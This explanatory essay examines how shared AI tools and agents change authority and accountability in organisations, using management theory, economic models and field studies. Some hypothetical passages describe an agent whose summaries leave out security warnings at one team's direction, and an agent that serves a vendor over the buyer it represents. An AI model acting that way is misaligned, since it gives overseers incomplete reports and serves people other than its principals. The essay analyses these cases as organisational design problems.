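# AI tools in organisations: shared assistants, changing authority and accountability for decisions

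## Authority in organisations and the places AI tools take in them

Many organisations now use AI tools that more than one person directs. Some only answer questions and draft text. Others, called AI agents, also use tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing records or deploying code (putting a new version of a program into live use). Once a system can act, an organisation has to decide whose instructions the system should follow, who may change its settings and who answers for the result. Managers had long faced the same questions about people, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from management theory, economics and the study of government.

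### Authority, responsibility and accountability

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an agent should act on. The agent can be human, such as a lawyer acting for a client or an estate agent acting for a seller. Inside a company, the principal is usually someone with formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision and comes from a role, a rule or a delegation. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and whoever has the information often holds it. Delegation means giving another person or system a limited right to act, which the giver can withdraw.

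People often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, so the terms need careful definition. Responsibility is the duty to get a piece of work done properly. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The second definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on the European Union that describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The forum might be a board, a court or a line manager. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into steps. The actor gives reasons, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If the actor cannot face consequences, the process is closer to reporting than to accountability.

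In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is the looser sense: a manager whom colleagues praise as "very accountable" may just be conscientious. The mechanism is more useful for deciding who answers for a piece of software, because a company applying it has to name both the person who must explain and the person entitled to ask.

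Henri Fayol, a French mining executive and one of the first writers on management, thought authority and responsibility belonged together. His *General and Industrial Management*, first published in French in 1916, calls responsibility a "corollary of authority". In practice the two are easily separated, even in an order for laptops.

Suppose a finance director may approve any purchase up to €100,000. Before going on leave, the director delegates part of that right to a deputy, for two weeks and for orders under €50,000. A buyer has the job of getting forty laptops to new staff by the end of the month but cannot approve the order, so the deputy does. The laptops lack the encryption that company policy requires, and the audit committee asks the director to explain the purchase, even though the director was on leave when the order went out.

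The buyer was responsible for buying the laptops but had no authority to approve the purchase. The deputy had limited authority, delegated by the director, to sign for it. The director neither chose the laptops nor signed for them, but still has to explain the purchase to the committee because delegating the right to sign did not transfer accountability. The deputy also has to explain the purchase, but to the director.

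### One boss or two

Fayol's best-known rule for keeping these lines clear is unity of command: "an employee should receive orders from one superior only". HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* quotes his warning that authority, discipline, order and stability would suffer if the rule were broken. It adds that he saw "dual command" as one of the great sins of management, because it made subordinates hesitate and set managers against each other. The rule goes with what Fayol called the scalar chain, a line of authority from the top of the firm to the bottom, which organisation charts still show. The management textbook from Lumen Learning traces that chain to military practice and the one-superior rule to the biblical teaching that no man can serve two masters.

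The rule is appealing because if two orders conflict, the same person gave both and can say which one stands. If something goes wrong, people can follow a single line of authority upwards.

Fayol's companion rule, unity of direction, requires one head and one plan for all activities that share an objective. The two rules don't conflict in a small workshop, but they do in a company that builds aircraft. *The Matrix Organization* (Stuckenbruck, 1979) describes how the aerospace industry had many projects that were not especially large but were too complex for any single discipline. Senior managers wanted one point of responsibility for each project, but they did not want to pay for every project to become "a little empire of its own", with its own engineers, buyers and accountants. So the specialists stayed in their departments and also took direction from a project manager.

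That arrangement is the matrix organisation, in which one worker answers to two managers. *The individual in a matrix organization* calls them the functional manager, who runs the specialist department, and the project manager. A test engineer might take technical standards from the head of engineering and deadlines from the manager of a satellite project. In Fayol's terms, the firm has kept unity of direction for the satellite by giving up unity of command for the engineer.

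Firms accept the quarrels that follow partly because two projects can share one expensive specialist, and partly because the conflict between standards and schedule exists anyway. If the test engineer answered only to the project manager, a shortcut on standards could go through without anyone senior objecting, while if the engineer answered only to the head of engineering, no manager would defend the schedule. A matrix gives each concern a manager with the standing to press it, so the company hears the disagreement before the satellite is launched.

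This works only if the two managers have some way to settle disagreements. Ford and Randolph's definition, cited in Roffey Park Institute's *Living in a Matrix* (2015), allows for this because it includes both a "multiple command structure" and the support mechanisms, culture and behaviour that go with it. A firm that changes only its organisation chart has adopted only the command structure.

In the late 1970s an article in McKinsey Quarterly judged that the matrix, which promised the advantages of both functional and product autonomy, "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". *Shifting gears to matrix* reports a more basic objection, that without unity of command responsibility disperses and accountability becomes very hard to pin down. Some functional managers shared that view, particularly after a badly planned reorganisation, which suggests that poor execution accounts for at least some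 of the hostility. Vantage Partners' *Lost in the Matrix Organization* (2021) repeated the old joke that a matrix is a design in which everyone can say no and no one can say yes, and found after a study of several years that this described daily life at many companies. Consultancies have an interest in finding problems they can help with, but the complaint that decisions stall because too many people can block them has hardly changed since the 1970s.

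A person with two bosses can notice that their orders clash, wait a day and ask them to meet. Fayol considered such hesitation a drawback, but in a matrix organisation it is also useful because it gives the managers time to resolve the conflict before anyone acts. An AI agent that carries out an instruction within seconds does not give them that time unless someone has built in a pause.

### Four positions for an AI tool

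How much of this matters for an AI tool depends on its role in the organisation. The same model can help one employee with email or run a company's release process, and it works with different people in each case. Developers' rules for their models partly cover this difference by distinguishing the operator, the business that sets up the assistant, from the user, the person who talks to it. Inside a company, it helps to ask separately who instructs the tool, who configures it and who can see what it does, since these are often different people.

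| Position | Who instructs it | Who configures it | Who sees its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | One employee | That employee, within any limits the IT department sets | The employee, who decides what to pass on |
| Assistant shared by a team | Any member of the team | Usually one member or an administrator | The whole team, in a shared channel or document |
| Step in a workflow | Nobody in the moment; an event such as a new invoice starts it | The owner of the process | The next step in the process, and staff who handle exceptions |
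| Agent with its own account | Several people, a schedule or another program | An administrator grants access; one or more teams write its instructions | Anyone who uses the systems it changes, often after the fact |

The personal assistant comes closest to Fayol's rule because it takes instructions from one person, but the firm may not know it exists. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The comparison is rough because some of those employees were studying rather than working, but the ONS suggests that staff who pick up tools on their own may explain part of the gap. Larger businesses were also much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. The US Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026)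 found a similar pattern in the US. Workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and some workers used it without their firm having formally adopted it. Colleagues who receive a budget memo from such an employee may not know that an assistant drafted it.

The two-boss problem appears on a small scale with a shared assistant. A product manager asks the assistant in the team's channel to shorten a customer notice, and an hour later a lawyer asks it to put the warning back. Neither outranks the other, and the person who configured the assistant may have had no view on customer notices.

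The line between personal and shared tools is also less firm than it appears in the table. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, and found that 26.6% of users use "skills", a feature that lets people share instructions for complex workflows. When an employee runs a colleague's skill, only the employee talks to the agent, but the colleague wrote some of the instructions it follows.

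An AI tool's principals are even harder to identify when the tool is a step in a workflow. For example, an AI step might read incoming invoices, pay the routine ones and send the odd ones to a clerk. Nobody tells it to pay a particular invoice; it follows instructions that the process owner gave it, perhaps months earlier. The clerk sees only the invoices it sends, so if it wrongly treats one as routine, the supplier may be the first to notice.

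An agent with its own account holds the position most like the test engineer's. It has its own access to company systems, so it can work without any particular employee present, and several managers can direct it for different purposes. It often changes something in a system rather than replying on a screen, so a manager who never spoke to the agent can find that a price list, a calendar or a live product has changed since the day before.

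### How common agents are

National statistics mostly count all kinds of AI together, so it is hard to tell how many businesses use agents. The closest official category is AI decision-making systems, reported in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In the agency's spring survey, 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. Of those, 13.7% used AI decision-making systems, up from 5.7% of AI-using businesses a year earlier. This means about 2.6% of all Canadian businesses used such systems, up from about 0.7%. These systems are not necessarily agents, so the figures are only a proxy for agent use.

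Data from the companies that make agents show much faster growth, but cover only people who have already signed up. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside software development, the work OpenAI first designed Codex for. Each week, more than a tenth of users managed three or more agents at once at some point.

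Estimates of business AI adoption vary so much between surveys that a single percentage means little without its method. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares two US estimates from late 2025, one of 18% and one of 78%. The lower figure counts each firm once, while the higher one gives large employers more weight. Weighting does not explain the whole gap, because the Census Bureau's survey reaches only 32% when its researchers weight it by employment. The ONS points to differences in what surveys ask and who answers. Surveys that ask senior executives whether the firm uses any AI at all produce higher numbers than surveys that ask about use in particular functions.

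AI agents and matrix structures are both most common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2026, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### The release agent

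In an invented software company of that larger kind, Priya heads product, Sam heads security and Ana heads finance. All three direct one AI agent, which has its own account. The agent schedules software releases, reads budgets and deploys code.

Priya, Sam and Ana can each legitimately give the agent instructions. Priya tells it which features to release and when, Sam tells it which security checks a new version must pass, and Ana tells it how much a release may add to the company's hosting bill. None of the three is another's boss, and if they cannot agree, they take the matter to the chief executive. The agent is in the same position as the test engineer, but with three managers instead of two.

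At the start, Priya also holds release approval, the formal authority to decide that a version may go live. For an ordinary release, Priya asks the agent for a Thursday slot. The agent finds one, compares the expected hosting cost with Ana's budget and confirms that the version has passed Sam's checks. Priya approves, and the agent deploys the code. If customers then lose access to their accounts, the chief executive calls Priya, who had the duty to deliver the release and the right to stop it. One person holds the responsibility, authority and accountability, much as Fayol would have wanted.

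Then a reorganisation moves release approval from Priya to Sam. Priya still heads product, still has to deliver new features on time and may still ask the agent to plan a release, but can no longer approve its going live. Sam now has that authority but is not responsible for the product calendar, so a delay affects Sam much less than Priya. Ana's authority over the budget is unchanged.

The chief executive announces the change by email, but the agent's written instructions will still name Priya as the approver until somebody edits them.

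## How AI tools move decisions between people and teams

Suppose somebody corrects the release agent's instructions the same afternoon to name Sam as the approver. On Thursday the agent sends Sam a request to release a new version, with a summary of the test results and a recommendation to go ahead. Sam has a dozen other things to read, sees nothing odd in the summary and approves. The reorganisation gave this decision to security, and Sam has formally made it. But the product team still made most of it, because Priya chose the features, Priya's team wrote the criteria the agent uses to judge whether a version is ready, and Sam had no independent information about either.

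### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this gap with a manager who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who can suggest one. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random. Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The manager succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

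An informed manager picks the project that suits the manager best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, the manager accepts the proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than no project. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore has real authority when the manager is uninformed (probability 1 − *E*) and the subordinate is informed (probability *e*), which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

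| Situation | *E* | *e* | Manager chooses | Subordinate has real authority | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A tool informs the subordinate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The manager is also overloaded | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The manager has the same right to decide in every row, but the share of projects going ahead that the subordinate settles rises from three in eight (0.30 out of 0.80) to almost four in five (0.72 out of 0.92).

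In the model, a better-informed subordinate also makes the manager check less, so *E* falls as *e* rises, although the table treats the two as separate. The manager keeps investigating until the marginal cost of doing so equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is what the manager gains from the best project and α is the share of that gain the manager can expect from the subordinate's favourite. When *e* is higher, the manager therefore gains less from checking. As a rough example, if α is 0.5 and the marginal cost rises in proportion to *E*, a tool that raises *e* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers *E* from 0.50 to about 0.39. The subordinate's real authority then reaches 0.55, compared with 0.45 if *E* had stayed at 0.50, even if no one is overloaded.

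Sam is in the manager's position for release approval, despite not being Priya's boss, because Priya can propose a release and Sam can refuse it. Urgency weakens Sam's position. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time a manager should spend investigating before accepting a proposal. Having several superiors can reduce or increase a subordinate's influence. Superiors who disagree may each check more carefully and veto more often, but in a more collegial firm a subordinate may play them off against each other.

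A busy manager like Sam may usually accept proposals unread, but if some versions of a proposal could do real damage, Sam can refuse to sign until Priya produces evidence that rules those versions out. The evidence has to be what economists call hard information, meaning that Sam can verify it. Aghion and Tirole mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for software, where a test log is close to hard information and an agent's summary of the log is not.

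They also argue that a firm in their model always benefits from overloading managers with more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because people have more reason to show initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. This benefit depends on the subordinate being a person who needs such a reason, so it may not apply when the subordinate is an AI tool.

### When the informed party is an AI system

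*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to the model. The AI replaces the manager's own investigation and finds the manager's preferred project with probability *E*, at no extra cost. A human employee still has to work to learn anything. The manager decides whether the AI or the employee has the final say.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. The employee therefore works until the marginal cost of effort reaches (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that the AI finds something and *b* is the employee's benefit from a favourite project. An employee who has the final say works until that cost reaches (1 − β*E*)*b*, where β is the share of *b* the employee would get from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, employees work at least as hard when they make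 the decision. Under both arrangements, though, employees work less as the AI improves, and Athey and colleagues worry that they will "fall asleep at the wheel".

An AI can leave the manager worse off if it leads the employee to work less. The paper's simplest cost function shows this when the AI has the final say and the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the manager as the manager's own. With no AI, the employee always finds a project and the manager gets 0.80 of the maximum. With an AI that succeeds 30% of the time, the employee's chance of finding a project falls to 0.70 and the manager's expected payoff to about 0.69. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the manager does better than with no AI. A firm could therefore have good reason to choose a less reliable system than it could afford, to keep people working. At 80% and above, giving the AI the final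 say is always best.

These results are theoretical and assume that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. Few companies could say that of an agent they have just installed. The basic model also assumes that the AI looks for what the manager wants. Athey and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the AI sometimes recommend a project that is worse for both the manager and the employee. A more awkward case for a company is an AI whose recommendations suit a third party.

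Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals": developers, platforms or advertisers who shape an agent's aims while its user believes they alone control it. They are writing about consumers and digital markets, but a department that configures a shared agent can be in a similar position. Suppose Priya's team tells the release agent to leave "minor" security warnings out of its summaries. The agent has nothing to gain from an early release, but Priya's team does, and the team now decides which warnings Sam sees. When an AI system is the informed party, real authority belongs largely to whoever set its criteria.

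Sometimes nobody exercises that authority on purpose. The threshold for a minor warning might be a supplier's default, or the choice of an engineer who has since left. Slides in the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) use the phrase "real machine authority" for a related problem, in which people have to monitor so many different situations that their judgement worsens and control passes to the machine.

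### What field studies have measured

The strongest evidence that AI blurs the line between departments comes from an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran one-day product development workshops there between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored their proposals without knowing who had used AI.

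Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (roughly 6%), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (roughly 10%) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (roughly 10%). One person with AI did about as well as a cross-functional pair without it, and the difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant.

When people worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to submit clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably because the more influential member's view won, while the proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two. The result for pairs is the experiment's closest evidence on authority, since it bears on whose view prevails when two departments share a task.

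Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Those with AI picked their own best idea roughly 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because their whole set was better, but the result suggests that AI may improve proposals while making people worse at judging them. The experiment did not change who had the right to make decisions. The best proposals went to business unit leaders, as the company had planned.

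Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found similar blurring over a longer period in a study of its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August of that year. Staff described becoming more "full-stack", meaning able to work outside their specialism. One back-end engineer built an interface that surprised the company's designers. Staff often asked Claude first about things they would once have asked colleagues, though about half reported no change in how their team collaborated.

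The transcripts provide firmer evidence than the self-reports. The average longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People steered less often but did not necessarily give up decisions. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they generally kept design choices that needed knowledge of the organisation. Some feared losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's output, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms would be a slow fall in *E*. The self-reports deserve some caution because the respondents work for the company that sells the tool and their answers were not anonymous.

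AI tools are likely to change tasks before they change authority. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months after giving a random half of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email (31% less). Their time in meetings did not change significantly, and Dillon and colleagues saw no sign that they had taken on new responsibilities. People can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening a meeting requires other people's agreement, and changing who approves a decision usually requires a senior manager's agreement as well.

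That experiment ended in 2024, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A shared agent that acts across departments might change responsibilities faster, because it reaches everyone at once. More recent work has not settled this. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment in after-sales service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found that AI sped up the service and improved customers' view of it. But the AI only suggested text, and staff still made every final decision.

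### Reporting lines and management layers

Claims that AI is removing layers of management rest on weaker evidence. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article, cites a figure from the consultancy Korn Ferry that about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Employees can see that a layer has gone, but they are less able to tell whether AI was the reason. *Where Organizations Stand on AI and Span of Control* (APQC, 2026), a survey report, calls AI's impact on how companies manage spans of control (the number of people who report to one manager) "uneven" and notes that many are still evaluating or piloting it.

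Removing a layer of managers predictably increases the average span, the number of direct reports per manager. A firm with 1,000 front-line workers and three levels of managers can give each manager ten direct reports. With two levels, each manager needs about 32. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that the increase is unavoidable whenever AI lets a firm cut levels while keeping at least the same front-line capacity. A manager with 32 reports has less than a third of the time for each that a manager with ten has, so *E* is likely to fall unless a tool makes up the difference. Managers may already be under strain. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Fortune (2026), 75% of human resources leaders believed that managers were overwhelmed by their expanding responsibilities.

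Theorists disagree about whether AI widens spans of control from the start. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm whose workers pass hard problems up to experts. In this model, weak automation narrows the span because the firm needs fewer workers but about as many experts. The firm trains its remaining workers to handle more problems themselves only when automation improves, and it then needs fewer experts to supervise them.

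Some evidence suggests that firms are changing what they look for in staff. *Skill Deprioritization*, an article in *Management Science*, found that firms cut demand for organising skills that generative AI can cover, and did so more sharply after the release of GPT-4. But knowing that a firm has removed a layer of management or reduced its demand for a skill is not enough to tell who now makes the decisions. When a company removes a product director, the director's approvals may pass down to team leaders or up to a vice-president.

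### The case for tighter central control

Some people expect AI to move decisions up. The consultancy Deloitte argues that automatic data feeds can replace manual reports, which would let firms thin out management "without losing control or quality". This is a pitch rather than a finding, but Aghion and Tirole's formula supports the reasoning. Suppose the company gives the tool to the manager, and the manager's chance of being informed (*E*) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the subordinate's (*e*) stays at 0.6. The subordinate's real authority then drops from 0.30 to 0.12. It may fall further, because a subordinate who expects the manager to overrule every proposal has less reason to investigate.

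The most direct evidence on delegation also suggests that decisions move towards headquarters, though it predates generative AI. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compared more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, between which their use of predictive analytics (software that forecasts from past data) grew markedly. Headquarters decided what data to gather, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions and wider awareness of numerical targets among plant employees. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, added in an account of related research that access to real-time data might "Uberize" the workforce. These findings are associations, and a head office that already wanted more control might also have bought more analytics.

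A central office can also gain control by prescribing how staff use an AI tool, but it may get less work, and worse work, as a result. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and varied the rules for using it. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than people who used it as they liked. The study examined working methods and did not test changes in approval rights.

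The plant data and the Procter & Gamble experiment are compatible. Analytics software carried information from the factory up to headquarters, while the GPT-4 tool gave employees knowledge that had belonged to another department. An agent like the one Priya, Sam and Ana share could do both, since it can log every action for the chief executive and prepare each team's proposals. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who receives the information and who writes the agent's criteria.

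To find out whether an AI tool has changed who makes a decision, researchers would need to record whose preference wins when people disagree. Aghion and Tirole suggest several measures of real authority, including questionnaires, checking whom a decision benefits and counting how often managers overrule subordinates. They warn that the count can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Approval rates for AI recommendations are also hard to interpret, because an approver who accepts 98% of an agent's recommendations may have good reason to trust it or may have stopped reading them.

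A company with many product teams could test how AI shifts influence over decisions without changing its approval rules. It would give an agent to the people who make proposals in some teams and to the people who approve them in others, and ask both sides beforehand which option they prefer. If AI mainly strengthens the centre, headquarters should get its preferred option more often even where only the proposers have the agent. If it mainly strengthens whoever prepares the case, teams where only the proposers have the agent should see quicker approvals, fewer refusals and more outcomes that the proposers prefer. The company could also vary the agent's instructions. If decisions changed with the instructions, whoever was using the agent, that would suggest that the people who configure it influence the decisions.

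For a smaller check, Sam could have a colleague submit a few test versions with known faults, some mentioned in the agent's summary and others recorded only in the test log. If Sam stops only the versions whose faults are in the summary, the people who set the rules for the summary are making much of the release decision.

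## The assumption that an AI system has one principal

Suppose Priya tells the release agent to ship a new version now. A few minutes later Sam tells it to wait until the security team has looked at a warning in the test log. The model inside the agent receives both messages as text from "the user".

Most AI systems are built on the assumption that they have a single principal, one person whose instructions and goals define what the system should do. This is reasonable for a personal assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the assumption to the format in which models receive messages and to the way developers train them. It also appears in the memory that agents keep between conversations and in the tests researchers use to compare them.

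### One user role

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever set the assistant up), user and assistant. In the ordinary single-user format, everything a human types goes under the user role. Developers can adapt this format for a group by writing each person's name into the text, so that a single user message holds a line from Priya and a line from Sam. A format built for groups would give each person a separate role. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues evaluated offered that, so they wrote the names into the text for all 26 models they tested.

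According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its models learn from alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface combines consecutive user turns into one. If Priya and Sam both write before the agent replies, the model receives their messages as a single turn. It can tell who wrote what only if the application has added their names or the wording indicates it.

OpenAI's "harmony" format has five roles and ranks them in case their instructions conflict. A system instruction overrides a developer instruction, which overrides a user instruction. The ranking settles a dispute between the business that configures an agent and the employee who uses it, but not one between Priya and Sam, who are both users. The company could move Sam's instructions into the developer role, but they would then outrank Priya's on every subject, including the product calendar. It would do better to use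 the developer role to state which decisions are Priya's and which are Sam's.

Some interfaces also let a message carry a name. OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions interface, for example, lists a name field beside the role in developer messages. The name is only a label, because messages are ranked by role. A name typed into the text is even weaker, because Priya could paste in a line that begins with Sam's name.

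### One reward

Developers first train a chat model on example conversations, each with one good response, and then refine it using people's preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, *r*(*x*, *y*), which gives a single score to response *y* for prompt *x*. They model the chance that a rater prefers one response to another as σ(*d*), where *d* is the first response's score minus the second's and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

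In the customer notice example, the product manager wanted a short notice and the lawyer wanted to keep the warning. If half the raters think like the product manager and half like the lawyer, the best-fitting difference in score is zero. The reward model then scores the two notices equally, although neither group considers them equally good. If 70% prefer the short notice, the model scores it about 0.85 higher for everyone, including lawyers.

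The score could in principle depend on who is asking, because the prompt can include a name and a job title. But the model would need training examples in which the right response changes with the asker, or in which two askers want incompatible things. Yang and colleagues argue that the standard data, with one user role and one preferred response, lack such examples. Their argument relies on training methods published in 2022 and 2023. Large developers disclose little about their current data, so newer models may have been trained on more examples involving groups.

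### One memory

An agent that works for months also needs a memory. Most memory systems extract short facts from conversations, store them and look them up later. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two practices that these systems carry over from one-to-one chat. The systems use a person's ID only to keep that person's data in a separate store, and when two statements conflict, they overwrite the older one.

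Either habit could lose Sam's instruction. If Sam and Priya have separate stores, Sam's message that the release must wait may never come up when Priya asks for a slot. If they share a store, Priya's "ready" on Wednesday replaces Sam's "not ready" from Tuesday, regardless of which of them has the right to decide.

*GroupMemBench* tests memory in groups, using long workplace conversations generated with GPT-5 and questions whose right answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" means a piece of text to a language researcher and a login credential to a system designer. The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, but only 27.1% of those about decisions that had changed. A keyword search averaged 43.2%, as good as or better than most memory systems. The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that a baseline system had failed.

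*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats in which people already had an assistant. In one chat, nine people planning a trip move their departure from 1 May to 30 April, and someone later asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets. A good reminder uses the new date, although the request doesn't mention the change. A model with the full chat history scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one remembered fact and 0.303 on requests that involved conflicting facts. The requests also differed in other ways, so the conflict may not explain the whole drop. The strongest memory system scored higher than the full history at recalling facts (0.621 against 0.570) but much lower at using them (0.247 against 0.431).

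A memory system could safely discard the trip planners' old date because they had agreed on a new one, but it should keep both Priya's and Sam's statements because they have not agreed. To tell these cases apart, it has to record who spoke and whether that person could settle the matter. An assistant that listens to a group must also recognise who is speaking. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) points out that if the assistant confuses two people, one person's information ends up in the other's profile and can affect later replies.

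Researchers have been slow to notice such failures because most of their tests also assume one user. *GateMem* (2026) compares earlier memory benchmarks and finds that most involve a single user or a single stream of memories, and that none combines shared memory with limits on who may see what. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a different problem, in which tests treat the person an agent works for and the person it is talking to as the same user. A purchasing agent negotiating with a vendor, for example, would fail the buyer if it were as helpful as possible to the vendor.

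### From one goal to a weighted sum

With one principal, the agent's problem fits on a line:

choose *a* from *A* to maximise *u*(*a*)

Here *a* is an action, *A* is the set of actions the agent could take, and *u*(*a*) is the value of the action to the principal.

Suppose "ship now" is worth 10 to Priya and 0 to Sam, while "delay" is worth 2 to Priya and 6 to Sam. If the agent treats Priya as its user, it ships, because 10 is more than 2. If it treats Sam as its user, it delays, because 6 is more than 0. The decision depends on whose values go into *u*, which is settled before the agent starts comparing actions.

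Yang and colleagues put the problem with several principals like this, with *S* here standing for the context they share:

choose *a* from *A* to maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*S*, Π)

The sign Σ means that the agent adds up the terms for all the principals, numbered *i* = 1 to *N*. The sign ∈ means "belongs to".

| Symbol | Meaning | For the release agent |
|---|---|---|
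| *N* | The number of principals | Three: Priya, Sam and Ana |
| *U*ᵢ | The value of an action to principal *i* | 10 for Priya if the version ships now |
| *C*ᵢ | What principal *i* knows or has told the agent in private | A flaw that Sam has not yet announced |
| *p*ᵢ | The authority of principal *i* | Sam's right to approve releases |
| *w*ᵢ | The weight the agent gives principal *i*, zero or more | 0.6 for Priya, say |
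| *S* | The context that authorised people share | The release calendar |
| Π | The policy: who takes precedence and who may see what | "No version goes live without Sam's approval" |
| *F* | The actions that the policy allows in that context | Delay, until Sam approves |

The policy Π contains two kinds of hard rule. Precedence rules forbid the agent to satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Access rules let it reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. "Hard" means that no gain elsewhere can justify an exception. *Harness-MU* (2026) builds the same idea into its formula as a "fail-closed" principle, under which one leak to the wrong person rules out an action, however much it would please everyone else.

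To see what the weights do on their own, leave out Ana and the hard rules for a moment.

| Priya's weight | Sam's weight | Value of "ship now" | Value of "delay" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 | Ship |
| 3/7 | 4/7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.0 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 | Delay |

If Priya's weight is *w* and Sam's is 1 − *w*, shipping is worth 10*w* and delay is worth 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*). The two are equal when 14*w* = 6, so shipping is the better choice when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and delay is better below that. Neither person's preferences change from row to row, so whoever sets the weights makes the decision, and the formula takes the weights as given. It also assumes that Priya's 10 and Sam's 6 are on the same scale, which may not be true.

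Once we restore the rule that no version goes live without Sam's approval, "ship now" is outside *F* until Sam approves, so "delay" is the only action left. "Delay" is therefore the choice with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and would be even if Priya's weight were 1 and Sam's were 0.

Giving Sam a heavy weight would provide the same protection for ordinary releases, but not when somebody has enough to gain from skipping the security check. Suppose a large customer will sign a contract only if a feature is live this week, so that shipping is worth 100 to Priya. Even with weights of 0.3 for Priya and 0.7 for Sam, shipping now wins by 30 to 4.8, and Sam's weight would have to exceed 0.94 to stop it. The veto has the opposite drawback, since Sam can hold up a release worth 100 to Priya over a warning that matters little. That is a good reason to pair a veto with a right of appeal, which in this company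 Priya can make to the chief executive.

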